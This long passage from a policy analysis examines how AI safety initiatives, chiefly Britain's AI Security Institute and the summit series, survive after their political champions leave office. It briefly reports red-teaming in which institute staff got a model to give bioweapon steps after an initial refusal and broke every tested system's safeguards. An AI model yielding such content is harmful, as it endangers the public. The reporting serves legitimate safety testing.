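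However, the governing party changed only once between 1985 and 2008, when Labour won in 1997, so the finding of no effect rests on little evidence. The finding also doesn't seem to hold for parliamentary systems in general. *The Politics of Structural Reform*, a thesis on 142 Norwegian agencies from 1980 to 2014, found a much higher risk of termination after a change of government.

Researchers have also studied how long ministers and officials stay in their posts. Berlinski, Dewan and Dowding (2009) examined British ministers from 1945 to 1997 and found that the risk of leaving office rose sharply after the first public call for a minister's resignation. A scandal can thus remove a champion while the government stays in power. Huber and Martinez-Gallardo (2008) observe that there would be little reason to study ministers separately if they left only when governments fell.

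Petrovsky, Boyne and colleagues (2017) studied the heads of British executive agencies over the same years as the study of agency closures. Heads of poorly performing agencies retired sooner, but the researchers found no evidence that a change in political control made heads more likely to leave. Together with the results on closures, this means that poor performance tended to shorten heads' careers but not the lives of their agencies.

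This work helps estimate when a champion in a given job will leave, but it doesn't track the policies that the ministers and officials left behind. Advisers are probably even harder to study, because governments keep much less consistent records of who advised on what.

### Which executive orders last

Executive orders are easier to track, because the US government publishes tables showing what happened to each one. According to *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how presidents change existing orders, presidents revoked 31% of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 and amended 21%. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year. Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Donald Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. Presidents were less likely to alter orders when the public disapproved of them or when the other party controlled Congress.

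*To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017) is the main statistical study of how long executive orders last. Thrower later summarised, in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, her finding that orders issued during conflict with Congress last longer because they tend to be of higher quality and to have wider agreement.

The result may be fragile. *Executive Action that Lasts*, by Lowande and Poznansky, repeated Thrower's analysis after correcting errors in the data, including 65 revocations attributed to the wrong president. The corrections alone changed little, but adding or removing control variables could make the main effects positive, negative or insignificant. The most robust pattern was that presidents revoked more orders from predecessors with whom they disagreed. Thrower had measured disagreement both by party and by ideological distance, which can capture some of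 the difference between two presidents of the same party.

The count of revocations is misleading. A single order that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 accounts for about 23% of the revocations in Thrower's data. It revoked more than 360 orders that the White House called obsolete or inactive. Those orders had remained formally in force long after they stopped having any effect, so revoking them changed almost no policy.

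Lowande and Poznansky therefore measured something simpler, whether a president revoked an order during the next full presidential term. Presidents revoked about 11% of orders in that period, and the probability was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the other party. Even this measure doesn't give the revocation rate after a champion leaves, because the same president sometimes serves the next term.

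They also found that revocation rates varied with what an order did. Presidents eventually revoked 30% of orders that set rules or procedures, but only 21% of those that released, moved or reassigned government property or staff. Some of these actions are almost impossible to undo. In 2015 Obama recalled grenade launchers, tracked armoured vehicles and some other military equipment from local police forces. Trump revoked the order two years later, but by then the Defense Department had scrapped much of the equipment, so the revocation made no practical difference to what the police had.

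By this reasoning, an AI order that pays for a computing cluster should last longer than one that creates a task force, because once the government has bought the machines, revoking the order recovers little of the money. Policy feedback theory makes a similar prediction for a different reason.

### Using these figures for AI

For some kinds of AI measure, the studies provide a base rate (how often something happened in comparable past cases) that an analyst can use as a starting point.

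| AI measure | Closest historical record | Starting figure | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Orders issued 1937–2020 (Lowande and Poznansky) | 11% revoked in the next full term, more if the other party wins | Many old orders were routine |
| New US agency | Agencies created 1946–1997 (Lewis) | 3.8% end each year, fewer if created by statute | Small offices and research bodies are missing |
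| British unit under a minister | Executive agencies, 1989–2012 (James and colleagues) | No simple rate, but the risk rises when a new minister inherits it | AI units may have wider support, or narrower |
| US spending programme | Domestic programmes created 1971–2003 (Berry, Burden and Howell) | No simple rate, but a change in Congress matters | Says little about individual sponsors |
| International summit series | None of these studies | None | Needs its own case histories |

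The first row probably understates the risk to a recent order on a disputed subject, because its data end with Trump's first term. On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked 78 of Joe Biden's orders and memoranda, more than the combined first-year revocations by Bush, Obama and Trump in 2017. The historical 11% would have badly underestimated the risk of revocation for one of Biden's contested orders.

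Lewis's closure rate of 3.8% a year may not apply to AI testing institutes. He left out research institutions, bodies that only give advice and offices too small to appear in the government's manual, and a testing institute could fall into any of these groups. Small research units may be easier to close than whole agencies, which would make the rate too low for them, or they may last longer because few politicians notice them.

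These data sets also don't record whether a measure had a champion, so the rates average over agencies that one politician fought for and agencies that a department set up routinely. A measure that depends heavily on a champion might do better than average while the champion is in office and worse afterwards. The finding about British ministers supports this expectation, but neither it nor the averages show how much worse the measure would do.

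The relative risks probably carry over to AI more easily than the absolute rates. A hostile party plausibly raises the risk to an AI agency, as it did for agencies that dealt with grain or banking. But nobody yet knows the starting rate for AI agencies, so the yearly risk could rise from 4% to 7% or from 10% to 17%.

AI institutions are too young to supply that rate themselves. Suppose ten countries each opened a testing institute three years ago and all ten are still open. That makes thirty years of institutional life without a closure, which sounds reassuring. But if the true risk were 9.5% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no closures:

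$$(1-0.095)^{30}\approx 0.05$$

The record would therefore be consistent with any risk from near zero to more than twice the one Lewis found. The calculation also treats the ten institutes as independent, although a loss of international interest in AI safety could threaten several at once.

An institute's quiet early years may also be a poor guide to its later ones. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) assume that politicians can't be sure how a new agency will behave and that closing one is costly and hard to reverse, so politicians have a reason to wait and learn before they act. Lewis describes earlier work by Carpenter that found the risk of termination doesn't steadily rise or fall as an agency ages. An institute's first few years could be its safest because nobody has yet formed a firm view of it.

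These studies also miss many failed measures because they include only agencies, orders and programmes that were actually created. If a minister planned an AI institute but lost office before the cabinet approved it, the institute would not appear in the data. The loss of a champion may do most of its damage at this stage. Official lists also tend to omit pilot projects, informal working groups and promises that a government quietly dropped. For a similar reason, Kaufman's method missed many defunct agencies, and a list of AI initiatives compiled today from the websites of those still running would repeat his mistake.

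An analyst could start with announcements, such as every AI body or programme a government promised in a given year, and then find out what happened to each one. Yearly budgets, staff numbers and output, such as how many models an institute tested before release, would help show whether an initiative was still functioning. The analyst could then treat abolition as only one of several ways to fail, and compare an initiative's records from before and after its champion left even if it never formally closed.

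## Sunak's AI programme in Britain under his successors

On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) commits Britain to seeking an international agreement on this in 2027, when it will hold the G20 presidency. In the committee exchange, which Liam Byrne, one of the MPs, published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham, a Labour prime minister, credited the Conservative Sunak with establishing the AI Security Institute. The institute had warned Burnham in a letter the day before that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it.

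Sunak's AI programme has now been through one change of party and two changes of prime minister. Labour kept the institute, cancelled a supercomputer and later revived it, and promised a law that it has still not introduced. Comparing the programme's parts gives some idea of what kept each going. For AI, we can't learn this from the large data sets on agencies and executive orders.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

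Around 2012, progress at companies such as London-based DeepMind led some people in Britain to begin worrying about catastrophic risks from AI, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history from the Centre for the Governance of AI. But by 2022 the government had settled on a light-touch strategy, under which existing regulators would deal with AI wherever people used it. A white paper in March 2023 kept to that approach.

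The following month, the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On 24 May, Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), he called AI the defining technology of our time, and the risks they discussed included existential threats. Two weeks later, he announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety.

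In June, Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. In April, Hogarth had warned in the *Financial Times* that companies were racing towards "God-like AI". He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, which was unusual for the head of a new unit with almost no staff.

According to a profile in TIME, Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, had helped to design the taskforce that spring. Clifford thought that governments knew how to talk to each other but had no established way of talking to OpenAI or Anthropic. He and Jonathan Black, an experienced official, then led the preparations for the summit. Henry de Zoete advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street and now directs the AI Security Institute, according to the institute's website.

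By mid-October, officials had a draft communiqué that warned of "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, as Fortune (2023) reported. Much of this language remained in the Bletchley Declaration, which the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed on 1 November. The declaration commits them to identifying AI risks of shared concern and building policies to deal with them, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Safety Summit 2023*, but it does not require any specific action. Several leading companies also agreed to let governments test new models before release.

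On the second day of the summit, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. In its announcement, the UK government said this put it on "a permanent footing", with Hogarth still as chair. No statute created the institute, so its permanence depended on later ministers wanting to keep it.

### How much of this was Sunak's doing

The release of ChatGPT explains much of the timing of the institute and the summit. The foreword to the institute's founding paper, which the UK government published in 2023, calls ChatGPT's release a "Sputnik moment", and *From Turing to Tomorrow* also presents the institute and the summit as responses to it. But other governments saw the same release and news coverage. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met the leaders of Spain, France and Poland as well as Sunak, and none of the other three called an international summit on extreme risks that year.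 Britain's government may have been more receptive than theirs under any prime minister, because Britain had DeepMind.

The AI companies may have influenced Sunak considerably. They had something to gain, since voluntary testing by a friendly government was likely to cost them less than the binding rules the European Union was then negotiating. They visited Downing Street shortly before he announced the summit. That visit can't have prompted the taskforce, which the government had announced a month earlier, but the companies had probably talked to officials before then.

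Officials and outside experts had also prepared parts of the programme. In March 2023, an independent review had recommended a large public supercomputer, and a different prime minister would have received the same advice. It seems less likely that the civil service would have organised a summit of world leaders in five months on its own.

Sunak's personal influence is clearest in the summit's subject. ITPro Today contrasted his warnings that humanity could lose control of AI completely with the White House's focus on bias, lost jobs and national security. He also insisted on inviting China. Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him shortly before the summit to ask him to withdraw that invitation. She had been in office only a year earlier, so she could realistically have been the one making the decision.

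On this evidence, most British prime ministers would probably have had some team studying advanced AI by the end of 2023. A summit that year about catastrophic risk, with China attending, depended much more on Sunak. The institute depended on him more than the team did, but less than the summit did. The United States announced its own institute in the week of the summit, so the idea was not unique to him, although his plans may have prompted the Americans to hurry. He seems to have added money, speed and a chair with direct access to the prime minister.

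Most people who know what happened inside Downing Street benefit from the story that individuals mattered. Sunak wants a legacy and now advises two AI companies. Clifford has taken a senior job at Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, has written to ask the government how it assessed the conflict with his role as chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. The companies may also like to be remembered for asking for oversight. Burnham's praise for Sunak is a little more credible because it credits a rival party, but Burnham was not in government in 2023 and would not know who had the idea.

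Outside observers mostly judged how good the summit was, not how far the programme depended on Sunak. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the summit moved the world forward despite the carping. The Institute for Government was also fairly positive, but thought other countries had humoured Britain's ambition to lead as much as embraced it, and might not do so again.

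### The institute under Starmer and Burnham

When Sunak lost office in July 2024, the institute was eight months old. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. It had also announced an office in San Francisco and a partnership with Canada, and had released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, to the public for free.

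Labour did not object to Sunak's programme. Its election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, which was more than Sunak had wanted. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, Starmer's technology secretary, said he would legislate to make the companies' testing commitments binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. By then there were ten similar bodies in an international network, according to the AI Security Institute.

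On 14 February 2025, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said that it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team to study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) says that British policy "took a sharp turn".

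The change at the institute may have been smaller than its new name suggests. Its founding paper had already included both safety and security in its scope. In a 2025 letter to Parliament, Kyle wrote that ministers had to consider risks from the models themselves, which Sunak had emphasised at Bletchley, as well as from people who misuse them. The institute did lose its planned work on AI's wider effects on society, but it kept the work for which Sunak had founded it.

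Burnham made a bigger administrative change when he took office in July 2026, moving the institute to the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister. He also set up an AI Taskforce, chaired by Patrick Vallance, who had recently stepped down as science minister. According to Computer Weekly's *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* (2026), it is modelled on the taskforce Britain used during the Covid-19 pandemic.

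Burnham's government gave several posts to people from the institute. Ollie Ilott, its first director, now runs the taskforce's staff, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Jade Leung became the institute's chief technology officer under Sunak, and in September 2026 Burnham's government made her its vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Counting de Zoete, the director, at least three people who had worked on AI for Sunak's government were helping to run Burnham's AI policy. Vallance had also served under Sunak, as the government's chief scientific adviser for the first months of his premiership.

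The institute outlasted Sunak, but so did a small group of advisers and officials who knew each other and believed in the work. If they were the champions who mattered most after 2024, the institute has not yet lost all its champions.

The institute's funding has also outlasted Sunak. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg describes the institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. The Prime Minister's Office says that Burnham's first Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. Testing could be a large or a small part of the £500 million.

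### Is it still doing its job?

The AI Security Institute's main job is to find out what new AI models can do and how easily people can misuse them, and it was doing this well in 2026. One of its teams used thousands of automated questions to get an AI system to give step-by-step instructions for making a biological weapon, which the system had at first refused to provide (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). That spring, the institute published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

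These tests find weaknesses that companies could fix. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its staff got around the safeguards of every system they tested, but that this was becoming harder for the best-protected models. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as to break another released six months earlier. The institute's advice may explain some of this improvement, although the companies had their own reasons to strengthen their safeguards.

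By late 2026, the institute's work was also reaching the prime minister. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham on 29 November that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They thought AI's abilities might outgrow the means of overseeing them, but said they were highly uncertain. According to a longer extract in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), they also wrote that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to MPs the next day and cited the institute as one source of his new policy. The institute was thus informing policymaking, as its founding paper had said it would.

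The weak point is access to models. According to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the institute has no legal power to make companies hand over a model, so it relies on their goodwill. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British until US agencies had reviewed them. According to Stan, a US official said that the companies were American and the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. This was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

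The Trump administration reversed the request soon afterwards (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Before the dispute, the think tank CEPA had quoted a description of the institute's partnership with the US government as "very robust" because of the two countries' intelligence ties. Those ties did not prevent the request, though they may have helped to end it.

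During this interruption the institute kept its staff and money, but for two and a half weeks it could not count on testing models before release, the work it was best known for. Neither a British election nor a new prime minister caused the interruption. Burnham supported the institute and had met Donald Trump in New York two days before the story appeared. The institute's formal survival depends on the British prime minister, but its ability to test models before release also depends on the White House and a few company executives, whom an analyst looking only for British champions would miss.

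The missing law might have helped, but probably only in part. A British statute could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain. But if the White House told the same companies not to comply, they would have to choose which government to obey or delay their British release.

### The supercomputers

Sunak's government also promised computing power for British researchers. It planned to spend £800 million on an exascale computer in Edinburgh, which could do a billion billion calculations a second, and a further £500 million on the AI Research Resource, a group of machines for AI work. Labour shelved both plans in August 2024, a month after taking office. Ministers said the previous government had never set aside the £1.3 billion.

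The University of Edinburgh, which had by then spent £31 million on a building for the computer, objected loudly. In January 2025 Starmer's government published a plan to make public AI computing capacity 20 times larger by 2030. Clifford, whom Labour had kept on as an adviser, wrote the plan. That June, ten months after cancelling the earlier project, the government promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

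Three plausible reasons could explain the reversal. The university was an organised recipient with an empty building, and policy feedback theory predicts pressure from such recipients. Clifford had carried the idea from one prime minister to the next. The chancellor had changed the government's borrowing rules in October 2024, which left more room for investment of every kind. All three favoured the reversal, so its timing doesn't show which was decisive.

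Sunak's programme also included Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol. The government had already agreed to buy it, construction continued through the change of party, and Kyle opened it in July 2025. Labour treated this machine, which was already under contract, very differently from the one that had only been promised. This fits Lowande and Poznansky's finding that presidents revoke orders that move property or staff less often than orders that set rules.

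### The AI bill

The AI bill was Labour's own idea, so its progress tests Starmer's commitment rather than the durability of Sunak's work. Ministers removed it from the King's Speech of July 2024 but kept promising to introduce it. During 2025 they began to discuss a broader bill that might also cover the use of copyrighted work to train AI, an issue on which musicians, authors and technology companies bitterly disagreed. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords complained that the government had stalled and that companies did not know what to prepare for (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

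Burnham has not revived it either. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), his government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law, even though Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home. International talks could take years, so this is close to another indefinite delay.

Labour appeared to have enough votes to pass the bill. It won a majority of more than 170 seats in 2024 on a manifesto that included the policy, so the only veto player Tsebelis would count officially supported it. The bill's opponents outside Parliament included AI companies and, after January 2025, a US administration that disliked foreign regulation of American technology. A prime minister who cared enough could have gone ahead despite them and accepted the consequences. Starmer didn't, and no other minister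 was powerful enough to do so.

Another bill promised in the same King's Speech suggests how slow the normal process is. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services such as hospitals and energy companies report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. Ministers introduced it in November 2025, and a year later the Prime Minister's Office was still promising to pass it. If a fairly uncontroversial bill takes more than two years, a disputed one probably needs a champion who will stay in office for most of a parliament.

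| Component | Form | Formal survival | Functional survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Government unit without a statute | Yes, with a new name in 2025 and a new home in 2026 | Largely, with a narrower remit |
| Testing before release | Voluntary agreements with companies | Yes | Interrupted in autumn 2026 |
| Isambard-AI in Bristol | Machine the government had agreed to buy | Yes | Yes, open since 2025 |
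| Edinburgh supercomputer | Spending promise | Cancelled in 2024, revived in 2025 | Delayed |
| Science and technology department | Department created by the prime minister | No, abolished in 2026 | Its work continues in several departments |
| AI bill (Labour's promise) | Proposed statute | Never introduced | None |

### Why the institute lasted

In August 2024, the new government kept the institute but cancelled the Edinburgh computer, though Sunak had left both to the same department. The obvious explanation is cost, since the computing projects needed £1.3 billion that nobody had set aside, while the taskforce that became the institute had started with £100 million. Hostility to Sunak can't explain the difference, because both projects were his.

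The institute was already part of Labour's plans, because a government that intends to regulate AI companies needs people who understand their products. Its low cost therefore does not explain why Labour wanted it. Support has continued to come from several directions. In a Commons debate in December 2025, one MP urged ministers to use the convening power Britain had shown in 2023 to seek a global ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). But the AI bill also had general support of this kind and made no progress, so such support seems better at protecting existing initiatives than at producing new ones.

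The staff are probably the institute's greatest asset. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that it has attracted leading technical experts despite paying less than the private sector. If a minister closed it, many of them would go to AI companies and a later government would have trouble hiring them back, which is a reason to keep it open. But the institute could also gradually lose them to better-paid jobs without any minister deciding to close it.

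The institute's usefulness to the security services may protect it more now than it did at first. In a speech quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing, the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, named the institute alongside MI5 and GCHQ, which intercepts communications, as bodies that should be thinking about future dangers from AI. A prime minister who wanted to close the institute would now have to explain the decision to the intelligence chiefs. But Labour decided to keep it in July 2024, seven months before the turn towards security, so its security role can't be the main reason it survived the first handover, though it could well have helped with the second.

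The institute is valuable because it has access to unreleased models, which few other public bodies have. The companies also benefit, because they get free expert testing and some credibility. Burnham's government kept supporting the institute when access became uncertain in September, but losing access for a year would be more serious. Without new models to test, the institute would gradually lose its reason to exist and perhaps its best researchers.

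Outside companies are starting to benefit as well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that a British AI assurance industry, made up of firms that check whether AI systems are safe and reliable, has grown up around the institute and the Bletchley summit. They credit this industry with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year. Most of those jobs can't be due to the institute, since the government published the figures only about a year after the institute opened, and some of the firms in their account are much older. But these companies use the institute's methods and would like its help in winning government contracts, so they might well defend it.

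All of this evidence comes from successors who supported the institute. Starmer had promised to strengthen it, and Burnham relies on it for advice. Its survival shows that it can outlast its founder under friendly successors, but is little evidence of how it would fare under a hostile one. The institute has no statutory basis, so a hostile prime minister could probably close it quickly.

### The Manchester Compact

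Burnham was not an obvious champion of AI safety when he took office. His advisers told the *Financial Times* in early July 2026 that they wanted to revamp Britain's AI strategy and move it away from a "US-centric model" (UnHerd, 2026). Their argument was about industry and alliances. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment in his first week, thought his difficulty would be balancing domestic priorities against growing international tension.

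By September Burnham was talking about a global AI agreement and presenting Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). That month an Anthropic researcher resigned, saying that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, responded by writing to Burnham and the head of the United Nations, calling for a treaty (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

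In November Burnham went further and proposed a "Manchester Compact", named after the city region where he used to be mayor. Its four guardrails, as the Prime Minister's Office sets them out, are:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks.
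- AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors should not be able to get hold of it.

The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the December G20 meeting in Miami, where the United States hands over the presidency. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

The compact is still only a proposal, and its wording leaves the difficult questions open. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first guardrail, according to the institute's own letter. The third would achieve little unless the companies or their governments had to give the experts access. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China. The American position seems to be softening. The Trump administration has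 restored the institute's access, and in October it said that developers must report security incidents involving their models (The Straits Times), which is close to part of the second guardrail.

### A lasting institution or a new champion?

Burnham now fits the definition of a champion quite well. He is chairing the committee himself rather than leaving it to a minister, and on the weekend before his announcement he called Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak had met the heads of both companies in May 2023. Burnham has also repeated Sunak's preference for bringing countries together before legislating at home.

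His interest seems to have come largely from the institute that Sunak left behind. He told MPs that his intervention came from the institute, his talks with AI companies and conversations with other leaders. This reverses the usual story, in which a champion creates an institution that then has to survive alone. An expert body with access to the prime minister can turn a later prime minister into a champion if the evidence is alarming and that person is willing to listen.

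But Starmer had the same institute for two years, and it didn't have this effect on him. His government talked much more about economic growth from AI than about losing control of it. He may have been less interested, but the evidence he received was also less alarming. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham told MPs that British organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. A recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have used AI tools. The upcoming G20 presidency also gave Burnham an international stage that Starmer lacked. Almost any prime minister might have said something about AI in those circumstances.

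Parliament had been moving in the same direction. Two weeks before the hearing, Byrne and his colleagues published a report on AI safety that contained many of the same principles, as he pointed out to Burnham. The broad content of the four guardrails therefore did not depend on Burnham alone, but the decision to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda may have. The country that holds the presidency has a lot of freedom to choose its priorities, and its leader makes the final choice.

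If Burnham left office in early 2027, some parts of his programme would probably survive and others would not, as happened with Sunak's. The institute would still exist and could brief the next prime minister. Britain would still hold the G20 presidency, but a new leader could choose another theme and would have little reason to keep a name that promotes Burnham's home city. The Cabinet committee is the most vulnerable part, because prime ministers can create and abolish such committees without a vote or an order, and this one would lose its chair on the day he left.

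## AI and nuclear security summits after their founding leaders

Sunak's successors as prime minister inherited his institute, but other countries took over the summit series he began at Bletchley. After that, no British prime minister could end the series or keep it focused on catastrophic risk. Three more summits have followed, in Seoul, Paris and Delhi, and Switzerland plans to host a fifth in June 2027. Barack Obama began the Nuclear Security Summits in 2010, and he also used his own standing to bring leaders together over a danger that many of them had not been thinking about. His series stopped in 2016, as he was leaving office.

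### From Bletchley to Geneva

| Summit | Host | Place of safety on the agenda | Main text and signatories | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Rishi Sunak | The whole summit | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Yoon Suk Yeol, with Sunak | One of three themes | Seoul Declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU | China (ministers' statement) |
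| Paris, February 2025 | Emmanuel Macron, with Narendra Modi | Part of one of five themes | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI: about 60 countries and organisations | United States, Britain |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Modi | One of seven themes | New Delhi Declaration: about 90 countries and organisations | No major power |
| Geneva, June 2027 | Swiss government | Part of one of two priorities | Not yet negotiated | – |

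Counting themes is a crude way to measure an agenda, but the direction up to Delhi is clear enough.

The governments at Bletchley had already agreed that South Korea would co-host a smaller summit within six months and that France would host the next full one, so the series could continue after Sunak lost office without a new decision. At the Seoul summit, the government of South Korea's president, Yoon, gave innovation and inclusion the same prominence as safety. Yoon and Sunak chaired the leaders' session together by video, and the next day Sunak called the election that ended his premiership. Yoon declared martial law that December, and South Korea's Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, so both hosts had lost office within a year of their summit.

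Macron renamed the event the AI Action Summit. He wanted to attract investment and show that Europe could compete with the United States and China, and he announced €109 billion of mostly private money for AI in France as the summit opened. Safety became part of a theme called trust. JD Vance, who had been the US vice-president for three weeks, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety, and the United States did not sign the final statement. Britain, which had founded the series at Bletchley fifteen months earlier, also refused to sign. Its government thought the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

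*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) reports that Modi wanted to present India as a counterweight to the United States and China, and describes a decisive shift in Delhi from hazards to spreading AI's benefits. The summit was the first of the series in the Global South and drew about $200 billion in investment pledges, according to Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). All the G7 countries endorsed the declaration, whose seven pillars cover matters such as skills, science, access to computing and economic growth, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

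China also signed. But the text contained no concrete commitments, only references to voluntary schemes, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The Paris statement wasn't binding either, so the lack of obligations can't fully explain why Washington signed this text but not the Paris one.

Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister whose department is preparing the Geneva summit, attended the Bletchley summit and offered to host a summit while in Paris, according to the Swiss Federal Council. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists safe use under the second of two priorities. It is not yet clear what this will mean in practice. Guy Parmelin, Switzerland's president for 2026, said that Geneva would concentrate on international law and commonly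 accepted global rules (BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*). Five months later, Rösti said that international governance of AI was good if it was "minimal" (Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026)).

The Geneva summit probably depends less on one person than any earlier summit did. Seven ministers govern Switzerland jointly and take one-year turns as president, so Parmelin will no longer be president when the summit opens.

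### Why the subject changed

Sunak's departure doesn't fully explain why the summits' agenda widened, because it began to widen in Seoul, while he was still prime minister and a co-host. If he had won the 2024 election, he might have argued strongly in Paris for more attention to catastrophic risk, but he would have been a guest, and Macron would still have set the agenda. Donald Trump's return to office made a strong text on safety harder to negotiate, but Macron had chosen his five themes months earlier.

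The hosts themselves explain more. The AI summits have no charter, permanent staff or fixed membership, so each host can choose a new purpose. Hosts also gain little at home from warning about catastrophe and a good deal from announcing investments. Hosts and companies had a lot of money at stake in the summits, which helped keep the series going and also pulled it away from safety. That contradicts one assumption behind the theories of policy survival, which implied that a summit series would either lapse or lose its original purpose, partly because few people have money at stake in it.

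Formally, the series has survived very well. But by the Delhi summit it had largely stopped doing what Sunak founded it to do, though the Geneva summit could partly restore that function. Someone who thinks Bletchley neglected jobs, access and poorer countries would call this change an improvement.

### What the early summits left behind

The first two summits produced a set of company promises, a scientific report and a network of government institutes, all of which can exist without the summit series.

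Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework defining which risks from its models would be intolerable and how it would keep them below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't do this. The deadline was the Paris summit, and it had some effect even though Sunak and most of his ministers had left office by then. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and several others published frameworks in the last days before the summit. By the end of 2025, about a dozen of the twenty companies had published one.

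The Seoul commitments are weak because each company writes its own framework, judges whether it has complied and can rewrite the thresholds. No later summit has set a comparable deadline. In Delhi, companies made new voluntary commitments to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, but these had little to do with catastrophic risk. The Seoul promise to publish the frameworks may prove more durable, because a California law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to do so whether or not the summits continue.

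The governments at Bletchley commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent modern AI, chairs it. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full edition before Paris and the second, with more than 100 contributing experts, before Delhi. If Bengio's team keeps to this schedule, another will appear before Geneva. The report has continued to cover AI safety, the subject of the Bletchley summit, under every later host. It makes no policy recommendations, so a host with other priorities has little reason to object to it.

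The report still depends on Britain's AI Security Institute, which houses its secretariat, and on Bengio, whose reputation helps to recruit the experts. The United Nations has also created a scientific panel on AI, which could back up the report or lead governments to think they need only one of the two.

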